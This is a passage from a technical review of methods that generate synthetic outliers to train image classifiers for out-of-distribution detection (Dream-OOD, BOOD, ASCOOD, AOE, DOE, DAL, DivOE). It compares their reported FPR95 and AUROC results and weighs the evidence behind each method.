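None of these methods searches for the point with the highest loss. Suppose φ in the cat example were *E* + 3. The loss would be 0.14 for an outlier at 1 and 6.0 for one at 9, so an attack would choose the one at 9. VOS keeps whichever draw is less likely under the Gaussian, regardless of what the network predicts for it. NPOS keeps the most isolated of its candidates, which may well be the easiest to reject. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows a gradient, as PGD does, but the gradient is of a distance from the data rather than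 of the loss. The samples are "hard by construction" only in that they are near the data, so training on them is a weak form of implicit adversarial training.

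## How are outlier images made from the training data?

Unlike a sampled feature vector, an outlier image passes through the whole network. Corrupting a training photograph is the method that takes the least computation. More elaborate methods generate new images with a diffusion model, or use a classifier's gradients to corrupt the part of a photograph that shows its class.

### Corrupting a photograph

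Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, used four corruptions on natural images, applying one to each image:

- Jigsaw cuts the image into six to eight patches and shuffles them.
- Inversion replaces each value *v* in some colour channels with 1 − *v*.
- Mosaic blurs the image until it is unrecognisable.
- Speckle brightens every value by a random proportion of itself.

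The results then serve as the outliers in ordinary outlier exposure.

A corruption must change what the image shows, or the pseudo-outlier still belongs to its original class. Whether it does depends on the data. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored 7 is not a proper digit, so Ma and colleagues suggest flips for digits only. They leave out 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same after a flip, and also 3 when the flip is vertical. Some of the remaining flips can still produce what looks like a valid digit, since a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

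Two of the four corruptions seem to break the condition. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after one colour channel is inverted or speckles are added. Both changes are covariate shift, so training on these images as outliers could make a network less accurate on unusual pictures of dogs. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.1%.

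The table gives their FPR95 after training on full datasets. The real outliers were 300,000 web images.

| ID data | No outliers | Real outliers | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 78.6% | 60.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 77.4% | 73.7% | 59.1% |
| House numbers | 22.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

These results look better than those of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose network merely memorised the noise in its distorted images. Mixing several kinds of corruption may make memorising less useful. The networks here were also small, with three to five convolutional layers, so larger ones might behave differently.

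Rotation is a common corruption in anomaly detection, where a model learns one normal class and has to flag everything else. In *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025) treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal and used copies of its images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as outliers. Their loss pulls normal images together in feature space and pushes the rotated ones away. They found that rotated airplanes remain in-distribution, presumably because airplanes already appear at many angles. For that class, the loss therefore pushes apart images that belong together.

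The AUROC for airplanes was 89.7% with rotated images as outliers and 97.6% with real outliers. Cats, which rarely appear upside down, gained just as much from real outliers (83.9% to 92.1%), so the gap does not prove that rotated airplanes overlap with normal ones. Better evidence comes from an older loss that does not pull all normal images together. It did worse on eight of the ten classes but slightly better on airplanes and cars, the two classes where Lunardi and colleagues suspect overlap. The differences were at most about one percentage point, and the comparison includes no model trained without outliers, so it is unclear how much the overlap hurts.

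### Drawing unlikely features

Dream-OOD, the method introduced in *Dream the Impossible*, generates new images with Stable Diffusion, so it isn't limited to altering what is already in a photograph, as corruption is. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into an image. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors, and the diffusion model generates the image from them. The diffusion model can therefore also use a vector that corresponds to no word, which lets Du and colleagues generate things that would be hard to describe.

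Dream-OOD has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that each training photograph's feature vector points in the same direction as the vector for its class name.
2. Sample unlikely feature vectors around the most isolated training examples, as NPOS does.
3. Put each sampled vector into the prompt in place of the class name, and generate a picture.
4. Train a classifier on the real and generated images with the outlier loss from VOS.

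The first step is necessary because the diffusion model could not otherwise make sense of the features. Its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log \frac{e^{T(y)^{\top}z/t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{T(k)^{\top}z/t}}\right]$$

where *z* is the image's feature vector scaled to length 1, *T*(*k*) is the fixed vector for the name of class *k*, and *t* is a constant, set to 0.1. Suppose a photograph's product with "cat" is 0.9 and its product with "dog" is 0.6. Dividing by *t* gives 9 and 6, so the probability of "cat" is 0.95. Training raises the correct product relative to the others, which also draws each class into a compact group.

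Du and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of 100 classes. Adding more noise in the second step produced pictures further from the original class, but too much noise produced distant outliers that did not help the network learn a tight boundary. They also tried simpler ways of choosing the vector. The table gives the average AUROC. For the network trained without outliers, the score is the maximum softmax probability.

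| Vector given to the diffusion model | 100 ImageNet classes | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled image features (Dream-OOD) | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Class name plus learned noise | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Midpoint between two class names | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| Class name plus Gaussian noise | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Names of other classes | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| No outliers | 90.0% | 76.5% |

Midpoints between class names worked less well, partly because the pictures often still showed a known class. More surprisingly, prompting with other class names did worse in the ImageNet test than using no outliers at all. Those prompts named the 900 remaining ImageNet classes, so the method was close to outlier exposure with generated photographs of ordinary objects. This result supports the view that the most useful outliers lie near the known classes, where words are little help in finding them.

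Turning features into pictures works better than using them directly on some test sets and worse on others. On the ImageNet classes, Dream-OOD had a lower average FPR95 than NPOS, 38.8% against 44.0%, and on photographs of places its FPR95 was 20 percentage points lower. On textures, however, its FPR95 was 54.0%, against 9.0% for NPOS. Training on realistic pictures that resemble known objects may do little to help a network detect plain surfaces as outliers.

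### BOOD: crossing the decision boundary

In BOOD, Liao and colleagues kept Dream-OOD's aligned features and its decoding into pictures, but replaced the random sampling with their gradient search for the decision boundary. The search starts with the feature vector *z* of a training image of class *y* and repeats the update

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_z L(z_i, y)\right)$$

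until the classifier no longer predicts *y*, or for at most 100 steps. BOOD keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, moves each across the boundary and continues for *c* more steps before decoding the result.

In a two-dimensional example, let the vector for "cat" be (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" be (0, 1), and let the classifier choose whichever is closer in direction. With a step size of 0.05, each step subtracts 0.05 from a cat's first value and adds 0.05 to its second. The classifier labels a cat that starts at (0.79, 0.61) as a dog after two steps, at (0.69, 0.71), while a cat that starts at (0.96, 0.28) needs seven steps. BOOD would keep the first cat and, with *c* = 2, move it two more steps to (0.59, 0.81).

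The actual step size is 0.015, but each step changes all 768 values of a feature, so the step's total length is about 0.42. If the features have length 1, as they do in the alignment loss, even a single step changes a feature considerably.

The table compares BOOD with Dream-OOD. The near outliers come from NINCO and SSB-Hard, two collections chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers.

| ID data and test outliers | FPR95, Dream-OOD | FPR95, BOOD | AUROC, Dream-OOD | AUROC, BOOD |
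|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, five collections | 40.3% | 10.7% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, four collections | 38.8% | 35.4% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, near outliers | 67.2% | 64.9% | 82.1% | 85.3% |

BOOD's gain on CIFAR-100 is very large, with FPR95 falling from 58.8% to 5.4% on images of house numbers. Its gains on the ImageNet classes are modest, and it did slightly worse than Dream-OOD on one of the scenery datasets. The two methods take about the same time, nearly 17 hours in total. The boundary search takes about six minutes of that, and generating the images takes seven and a half hours.

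Liao and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. These results are for CIFAR-100.

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% |
| Gaussian noise instead of gradient steps | 19.0% | 95.0% |
| Steps away from the class centres | 40.5% | 91.6% |
| Random starting features | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| Boundary features decoded without moving them | 99.6% | 7.8% |

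Choosing features near the decision boundary seems to matter more than following the gradient. BOOD did no better than Dream-OOD when it started from random features, but it kept most of its gain when noise replaced the gradient steps.

Liao and colleagues tried taking from 0 to 5 extra steps (*c*) and got the best detection with 2. Too few steps may leave a feature too close to its original class, and too many may carry it into another known class. Smaller steps give a finer estimate of the distance to the boundary and follow the gradient more accurately, while larger ones change the picture more abruptly. The researchers describe no separate set of outliers for choosing these settings, so the CIFAR-100 result may be somewhat optimistic. That result did not depend much on the detector's size, with FPR95 between 10.7% and 11.2% for three versions of ResNet.

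### Is a flipped feature an outlier?

A cat's feature vector can change predicted class without becoming an outlier. The picture made from it may still show a cat, in which case the feature is much like an adversarial example. It may also show a dog, or neither. Only a picture that shows neither is a correct pseudo-outlier, and Liao and colleagues do not report how often each case occurs. Some pictures may well be wrong, since midpoints between class names often produced known classes in Dream-OOD.

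Classification accuracy is a poor check of whether generated images are real outliers. When BOOD decoded ID features without moving them, many of the resulting images should have shown known classes, yet accuracy was still 76.5%, compared with 77.6% for the full method in the same experiment. The small change in accuracy under BOOD is therefore weak evidence that its images are outliers.

The detection results are more informative. With unmoved features, the AUROC was 7.8%, meaning that the detector ranked most outliers as more normal than ID data. The full method reached 97.4%, which would be hard to explain if most of its pictures also showed known classes. Both versions used the same diffusion model, so it is unlikely that BOOD works merely because the network learns to recognise generated pictures.

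The sign function may help features leave the known classes. It changes every value by the same amount, including values that have little to do with cats or dogs. The feature therefore moves in other directions as well as towards the dogs, and can end up in a region with no real data.

BOOD's search is adversarial, but it attacks the image encoder rather than the final detector, which is a separate network. BOOD finishes generating the images before the detector starts training, so it cannot tailor them to the detector's mistakes.

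### Damaging the object and keeping the background

An image generated from a feature vector does not preserve the details of any particular photograph. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), argues that earlier synthetic outliers are often too far from the in-distribution data. Their method instead uses a diffusion model to edit training photographs, and it controls the regions that define the class separately from those that don't.

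Keeping the background is useful because a classifier may have learned the background instead of the object. In the Waterbirds dataset, the type of bird correlates strongly with the background, so a network can score well by recognising water. The network may then label a picture of water with no bird as a waterbird. Training on outliers that keep the water but destroy the bird can correct this mistake.

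Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes such outliers without a diffusion model. The method, ASCOOD, computes how the output for the correct class changes with each value of the image, and adds a large multiple of that gradient to the image:

$$x' = x + \eta\,\nabla_x f_y(x)$$

Suppose the waterbird output is 3 times a pixel on the beak plus 0.1 times a pixel on the water. With η = 0.2, the beak pixel rises by 0.6 and the water pixel by only 0.02, while the output rises by 1.8. The change damages the bird but makes the network more confident that the image shows a waterbird. ASCOOD can also set the smaller gradient values to zero, which preserves the background better. The network then learns to give the damaged image equal probabilities for all classes.

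ASCOOD reverses FGSM by making a large change intended to raise the network's confidence in the correct class, and then dropping the label. Because real networks are not linear, a large step along the gradient does not guarantee higher confidence. ASCOOD computes the gradient from the network being trained, so the outliers adapt as the network learns. This makes it a clearer case of implicit adversarial training than BOOD.

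The method also assumes that the largest gradients fall on the object. If the network in the example relied on the water instead, the two weights would be swapped, and ASCOOD would damage the water and keep the bird. Regmi shows outliers from late in training in which the birds are altered. But the network had an advantage because it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

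The table gives AUROC on outliers with misleading features (Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of faces) and on fine-grained outliers. In the fine-grained tests, the network learned some types of aircraft or car and had to detect other types as outliers.

| ID data | No outliers | VOS | NPOS | Real outliers | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.2% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 97.5% |
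| CelebA | 82.5% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 70.2% | 86.5% |
| Aircraft | 80.5% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 82.9% | 89.8% |
| Cars | 87.1% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 85.6% | 91.9% |

ASCOOD performed best on all four tasks. Training with real outliers gave worse results than training without outliers on two of them. The real outliers for Waterbirds were photographs of cars, which lack the misleading scenery. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed on Waterbirds and CelebA, but rose from 87.9% to 89.6% on aircraft and from 92.7% to 94.2% on cars.

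Regmi tested whether the increase in confidence matters, or only the damage. On cars, adding the gradient, as ASCOOD does, gave an AUROC of 91.9%. Subtracting it, which also damages the image but lowers the network's confidence, gave 86.3%, and shuffling the important pixels gave 85.4%. Both were below the 87.1% of an ordinary network. On aircraft, the two alternatives reached about 84%, which was better than an ordinary network but well below ASCOOD. This is fairly direct evidence that outliers work better when they are made to raise the current network's confidence.

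ASCOOD also rescales the features to a fixed length to limit overconfidence. Without this rescaling, AUROC was still 90.2% on cars and 88.7% on aircraft, so most of the improvement over an ordinary network does not depend on it.

On 100 ImageNet classes, ASCOOD had an average AUROC of 94.0% across three outlier collections, compared with 90.4% for Dream-OOD. Most of the difference came from textures, where ASCOOD led by almost 10 percentage points. Dream-OOD was slightly better on nature photographs.

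### The real data inside the generator

All these methods avoid collecting a set of outliers, but some of them still depend on real images from elsewhere.

| Method | Needs besides ID data | Outside images involved |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Corruptions that change the meaning | None |
| Dream-OOD and BOOD | Class names, a text encoder and a diffusion model | Billions of captioned web images |
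| ASCOOD on CIFAR | Nothing | None |
| ASCOOD on birds, faces, aircraft and cars | A pretrained network | ImageNet |

Stable Diffusion was trained on images from a broad crawl of the web. These almost certainly included house numbers, scenery, textures and plants, the kinds of outlier used in the tests. The claim that Dream-OOD and BOOD use "only" ID data is therefore true of the classifier's training set but not of the whole system. A test on house numbers does not show how well the method would detect kinds of image that were also absent from the diffusion model's training data.

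This hidden knowledge probably does not fully explain the gains. If access to other classes were enough, prompting for 900 of them by name should have worked well, and it did not. The diffusion model may help mainly by turning an unusual vector into a realistic picture.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that BOOD may perform worse on data very different from the diffusion model's training images, and Regmi makes the same criticism of pretrained generators in general. This could be a problem for specialised scientific or industrial images, where generated outliers would be especially useful because real ones can be hard to collect. Corruption and ASCOOD do not need a generator, but corruption requires someone to know which changes alter the image's meaning, and ASCOOD requires a network that already attends to the right part of the image.

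## How can training search for the outliers a model handles worst?

Choosing outliers by a rule, such as low density or closeness to a boundary, can miss the places where the network is most mistaken. Training can instead search for those places. Each step then has an inner search for outliers that the detector wrongly accepts, and an outer update that corrects the network on whatever the search found. With ℓ as the loss on an outlier, the shared objective is

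$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \max_{Q\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta, x')\right]$$

where *S* is the set of outlier distributions open to the search. This set needs a limit, because an unrestricted search for confident predictions would end at ordinary cats and dogs, where confidence is correct.

The search can move each input separately, move a whole distribution of inputs under a shared budget, or change the network's weights. All the methods below leave the labelled ID data unchanged but explicitly attack outliers, so they fall between implicit and explicit adversarial training. Two start from noise or generated images, and the other three start from real surrogate outliers, which someone still has to collect.

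### Attacking noise images

Hein and colleagues make half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing pixel values at random. They blur both kinds, which gives the noise some smooth structure, and then stretch the contrast back to the full range. For each noise image *z*, training minimises

$$\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u)$$

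The inner search looks for the nearby image *u* on which the network is most confident in any class.

A bound of 0.3 lets each value change by 76 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 8 in typical adversarial training on CIFAR-10. That much change could make a photograph's label wrong, but altered noise still doesn't look like a cat. The search takes 40 PGD steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach the bound. Noise makes up half of every batch.

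Hein and colleagues compared this method with simply training on the same noise without attacking it. Networks trained without the attack still made high-confidence predictions at some points near noise images, because random samples cover too little of the space around those images. The attack finds such points more efficiently and takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training, but it does not make the outliers any more like photographs.

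### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, start much closer to the ID data. They sample about 10,000 images from BigGAN, a large GAN, which they train only on the ID data. They give the generator random numbers with a variance of 2, which makes the images less realistic. Their method, AOE, then moves each image *x′* one step down the energy gradient:

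$$\hat{x} = x' - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x E(x')\right)$$

This is FGSM with the energy in place of the classification loss. The gradient of the negative energy is the average of the class outputs' gradients, weighted by the current class probabilities, so the step mostly raises the output of the class already most likely. The network is then trained to give every class equal probability on the altered image.

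The training loss depends only on the probabilities, but it can indirectly raise the energy, which is what the attack changes. The loss gradient pushes some outputs up and others down by the same total amount, and for a fixed sum of outputs, the energy is highest when they are all equal. For example, moving the outputs from (3, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) raises the energy from −3.1 to −2.1.

Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Wide ResNet for ten epochs with ε = 0.5, which is half the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The altered images still did not resemble the ID data, so the outlier label remained correct. The table gives averages over eight test sets: fooling images (patterns designed to produce confident mistakes), textures, cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and two kinds of pure noise. The rows marked "random noise" are a control in which Gaussian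 noise replaces the energy step.

| Score | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 89.4% | 33.1% | 79.2% | 54.2% |
| | Generated, unaltered | 94.4% | 21.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| | Generated, random noise | 94.7% | 17.4% | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| | Generated, energy step | 95.1% | 16.9% | 86.1% | 42.0% |
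| Energy | None | 86.9% | 43.7% | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| | Generated, unaltered | 93.8% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 42.4% |
| | Generated, random noise | 96.6% | 16.3% | 91.1% | 31.2% |
| | Generated, energy step | 96.8% | 16.0% | 93.7% | 24.7% |

The energy step gave the best result in every column, but random noise accounts for most of the improvement over unaltered images. With the energy score, noise accounted for 2.8 of the 3.0 points gained in AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 of the 9.3 points on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets consist of noise, which may favour networks trained on noisy images. The direction of the step seems to matter on CIFAR-100, where the energy step lowered FPR95 by 6.5 points more than random noise did. On CIFAR-10 the difference is too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

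Some detectors that need no outlier training came close to AOE on CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 95.6% and an FPR95 of 17.0%. AOE had a clear lead only on CIFAR-100, where the best of these detectors, ViM, had an AUROC of 90.1% and an FPR95 of 31.1%.

Compared with ordinary training, AOE slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered test images, from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Across all step sizes up to 1, the largest drops were 0.35% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100.

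Botschen and colleagues also attacked the test outliers with a single FGSM step. As the step grew, the AUROC of networks trained on unaltered outliers fell quickly, and beyond a step size of 0.75 it dropped below chance on some test sets. The AUROC of AOE networks fell more slowly and stayed above chance throughout. This attack is weak, though, because it takes only one step and tries to make the class probabilities uneven, whereas the detector uses the energy. An attacker who knew the detector would lower the energy directly over several steps.

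Training with PGD, a more thorough search, consistently gave worse detection than training with the single step. Botschen and colleagues also altered ID images to raise their energy while still training the network to accept them, which made detection significantly worse.

### Searching over weights

Wang and colleagues perturb the network and leave the outliers unchanged. Their method, Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure (DOE), starts from real outliers, using Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tasks and, for ImageNet, the much larger ImageNet-21K.

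Changing a layer's weights can have the same effect as changing the layer's input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input features *z* by a weight matrix *W*, and the perturbation replaces *W* with *W*(*I* + α*A*), where *I* is the identity matrix, *A* sets the direction of the change and α its size. Then

$$W(I+\alpha A)\,z = W\left[(I+\alpha A)\,z\right]$$

so the perturbed layer treats *z* exactly as the original layer would treat the transformed features (*I* + α*A*)*z*. For example, let a layer compute 3*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>, and let the features be (1, 1). Raising the first weight from 3 to 4.5 changes the result from 4 to 5.5. Keeping the weights and changing the features to (1.5, 1) gives 5.5 as well. Training on the perturbed network therefore resembles training on outliers that nobody has collected.

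This identity applies to the features that enter one layer. Wang and colleagues' theorem extends it to the input image by carrying the transformation back through the earlier layers. Each backward step requires a matrix *Ā* that satisfies *AW* = *WĀ*, where *W* now stands for the weights of the preceding layer. The proof uses *Ā* = *W*<sup>−1</sup>*AW*, which exists only if *W* is square and invertible.

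Real classifiers do not meet this condition. The Wide ResNet in the CIFAR experiments reduces each image to far fewer features and then to 10 or 100 outputs, so its layers cannot all be square. Where a layer has more outputs than inputs, no change to its inputs can produce some of the possible changes to its outputs. A weight perturbation can then create features that no image would produce. The proof also replaces each ReLU unit with a linear approximation, which is accurate only for changes too small to switch units on or off.

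Even for a network that meets the conditions, the theorem proves only that the transformed data follow a different distribution, not that they are closer to the outliers the model meets in use. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from its experiments.

### Worst OOD regret

Wang and colleagues measure how badly a network *h* can do by its worst OOD regret:

$$\mathrm{WOR}(h) = \sup_{D}\left[\mathcal{L}(h;D) - \inf_{h'}\mathcal{L}(h';D)\right]$$

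Here *D* ranges over outlier distributions, and 𝓛(*h*; *D*) is the average outlier loss. The second term is the lowest loss any network could reach on the same outliers. Subtracting it is meant to keep the search from choosing outliers that are hard for every network.

Taken literally, the subtraction does not change the search. A network whose weights are all zero gives every class the same probability for any input, which minimizes the outlier loss. The second term is therefore the same constant for every *D*, so the outliers with the highest regret are those with the highest loss.

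The difference comes from how DOE estimates regret. It multiplies all the outputs by a number σ, takes the derivative of the outlier loss with respect to σ at σ = 1, and squares it. A large value suggests that a simple change could reduce the loss considerably. For one outlier with outputs *f<sub>k</sub>* and probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*, the derivative before squaring is

$$\sum_k p_k f_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k = \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$$

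The first divergence is the usual outlier loss, apart from a constant, and the second also measures confidence. For outputs of (3, 0, 0), they are 1.00 and 0.73. Both are zero when the outputs are equal. On CIFAR-100, searching with this estimate gave an FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 30.3% when the search maximised the loss alone. The AUROC hardly differed, at 94.3% and 94.0%.

After a warm-up with ordinary outlier exposure, which lasts five of the ten epochs on CIFAR, each training step works as follows:

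1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of real outliers.
2. Compute the gradient of the estimated regret with respect to a perturbation of the weights, and scale it to length 1.
3. Average the result with the perturbations from earlier steps to obtain *P*.
4. Compute the outlier loss with the weights *W* + α*P* and the ID loss with the weights *W*.
5. Update *W* to lower both losses.

The perturbation is temporary, and the final classifier uses the unperturbed weights *W*. DOE draws α at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in each step. Fixing α at 0.1 gave an FPR95 of 53.2% on CIFAR-100, worse than ordinary outlier exposure.

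Compared with outlier exposure, DOE lowered the average FPR95 from 12.4% to 5.2% on CIFAR-10, from 45.7% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.8% to 59.8% on ImageNet. Part of the gain came from the score, because DOE used the largest output and outlier exposure used the maximum softmax probability. When both used the largest output, the reductions fell from 7.26, 20.30 and 13.97 percentage points to 5.9, 10.6 and 11.4, so the change of score accounted for about half of the gain on CIFAR-100.

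Adding random noise to the weights also helped, giving an FPR95 of about 32.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.4% for the search. Attacking the outliers' pixels with a method like PGD gave 45.2%, almost the same as leaving the outliers unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because small pixel changes have limited variety, while a perturbation that acts on every layer can produce more complex transformations.

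### Searching over distributions

A pixel attack limits how much each outlier can change. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the average change across outliers. Like a pixel attack, its method, DAL, starts from real outliers. It then searches over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the outlier distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into another.

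Suppose there are two outliers and ρ is 1. The search may move both by 1, or move one by 2 and leave the other in place. It can therefore use all the allowed movement on the outlier whose movement raises the loss most.

Searching over all such distributions directly is intractable, but an equivalent form needs only a separate search for each of the *m* outliers:

$$\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sup_{x'}\left[\ell(\theta,x') - \gamma\, c(x',x_i)\right]\right\}$$

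Here *c* is the distance moved and γ is the penalty per unit of distance. An outlier moves only as long as its loss increases by more than the penalty. After each search, DAL raises γ if the outliers moved further than ρ on average and lowers it if they moved less.

In practice, DAL takes ten gradient steps to move the features that enter the last layer. Unlike sampled feature vectors, the moved features still depend on an original image, so the loss on them can also train the earlier layers.

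DAL comes with a bound on the loss for unseen outliers. Let *R*(*ŵ*) be the trained network's expected loss on ID data plus λ times its expected loss on the outliers met in use. With high probability,

$$R(\hat{w}) \le \min_{w} R_\rho(w) + \lambda\kappa\,\max\{d-\rho,\,0\} + \text{sampling error}$$

where *R*<sub>ρ</sub>(*w*) is the same quantity for the worst outliers within distance ρ of the surrogates, *d* is the Wasserstein distance between the surrogates and the outliers met in use, and κ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change with distance. The sampling error shrinks as the numbers of ID examples and outliers grow. If *d* is 12 and ρ is 10, the middle term is 2λκ, whereas ordinary outlier exposure has a corresponding term of 12λκ.

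The bound's first term grows with ρ, so a larger ρ is not always better. If ρ is large enough for the search to reach the ID data, no network can be confident on that data and unconfident everywhere the search goes. On CIFAR-10, with all other settings unchanged, FPR95 was 2.6% at ρ = 10 and 95.5% at ρ = 100, and AUROC at ρ = 100 was close to chance. The bound cannot be used to choose ρ, because *d* is not known in advance. It also assumes that training finds the best weights exactly, and it limits the average loss rather than FPR95.

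DOE has a weaker guarantee. Its theorem bounds how far a network trained on a finite sample falls short of the best value of DOE's objective, but the bound has no term for the distance to unseen outliers.

The surrogates for DAL came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures. In five runs on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 41.5% with outlier exposure to 30.2% with DAL (standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3 points). Both methods scored inputs by maximum softmax probability, so the choice of score does not explain the difference. In a near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, but AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, at 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on CIFAR-100.

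### Altering only half of the outliers

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) returns to attacking pixels. Its method, DivOE, runs PGD on half of the real outliers in each batch and leaves the other half unaltered. These FPR95 results show that the proportion was critical.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
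| Outlier exposure, none altered | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| DivOE, half altered | 11.7% | 24.8% |
| DivOE, all altered | 22.1% | 43.2% |

Altering every outlier was far worse than altering none. One likely reason is that the network then never trains on unaltered pictures of unfamiliar things, which are what the test sets mostly contain. Zhu and colleagues explain the result by diversity. On CIFAR-100, a statistical measure of the spread among the training outliers was 0.113 with DivOE and 0.059 with ordinary outlier exposure. The pixel attack in the DOE experiments may have achieved so little because it also altered every outlier. AOE alters every outlier yet still improves detection, but it takes only a single step, and training with PGD instead gave worse results.

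DivOE's benefit is modest. On ImageNet, it lowered FPR95 from 61.9% to 60.1%. Its accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of outlier exposure's on all three datasets.

DivOE's theoretical guarantee covers a much simpler problem, in which a linear classifier separates ID data from outliers and the two follow Gaussians of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The theorem sets an upper bound on the share of outliers that the classifier accepts, and this bound falls as the altered outliers move closer to the boundary. But the proof assumes that the attack moves them closer, which is the main thing that needs proving. The bound also applies to errors on the original two Gaussians, so it does not cover new kinds of outlier. DAL's bound at least includes the distance to the outliers met in use.

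### How well the weight search holds up

DOE's results are much less favourable in the DAL and DivOE experiments than in its original experiments. The table compares the average FPR95 of outlier exposure and DOE in the three sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Surrogate outliers | CIFAR-10, exposure | CIFAR-10, DOE | CIFAR-100, exposure | CIFAR-100, DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DOE | Tiny ImageNet | 12.4% | 5.2% | 45.7% | 25.4% |
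| DAL | 80 Million Tiny Images | 4.7% | 4.0% | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| DivOE | Tiny ImageNet | 13.8% | 7.4% | 27.7% | 30.7% |

DOE's 20-point gain on CIFAR-100 shrank to about two points in the DAL experiments, and in the DivOE experiments DOE did three points worse than outlier exposure. It also did worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet (65.9% against 61.9%) and on house numbers (8.9% against 4.0%). The three sets of experiments differ in their test collections and training settings, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Zhu and colleagues describe DOE as sensitive to the tuning of the weight perturbation, which is consistent with its poor results at a fixed strength of 0.1. All three sets of experiments found a gain on CIFAR-10, so that result is better supported.

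Searching over weights and pixels together worked better than either search alone in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR tests. Adding DivOE to DOE lowered FPR95 from 7.4% to 6.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.7% to 20.3% on CIFAR-100. However, the combination was less accurate on CIFAR-100 than ordinary outlier exposure (71.4% compared with 75.4%). On ImageNet and house numbers, the combination improved on DOE but did worse than DivOE alone. Its FPR95 was 64.2% on ImageNet and 4.2% on house numbers, compared with about 60% and 2.2% for DivOE.

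## Do generated outliers improve detection in head-to-head tests?

In tests that compare many methods under the same rules, generated outliers usually improve detection only slightly, and sometimes not at all. Most of the large gains described so far come from papers that introduce a method, each with its own choice of test sets, scores and training schedules.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on shared data. The benchmark has four in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset that takes less compute. On all but the full ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method, normally for 100 epochs, so the results show how much scores vary by chance.

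The benchmark's outliers for training, tuning and testing share no classes. To build the training outliers for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes absent from Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. They also deleted 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlap with CIFAR. The first version of OpenOOD let training and test outliers share classes, which, they point out, turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

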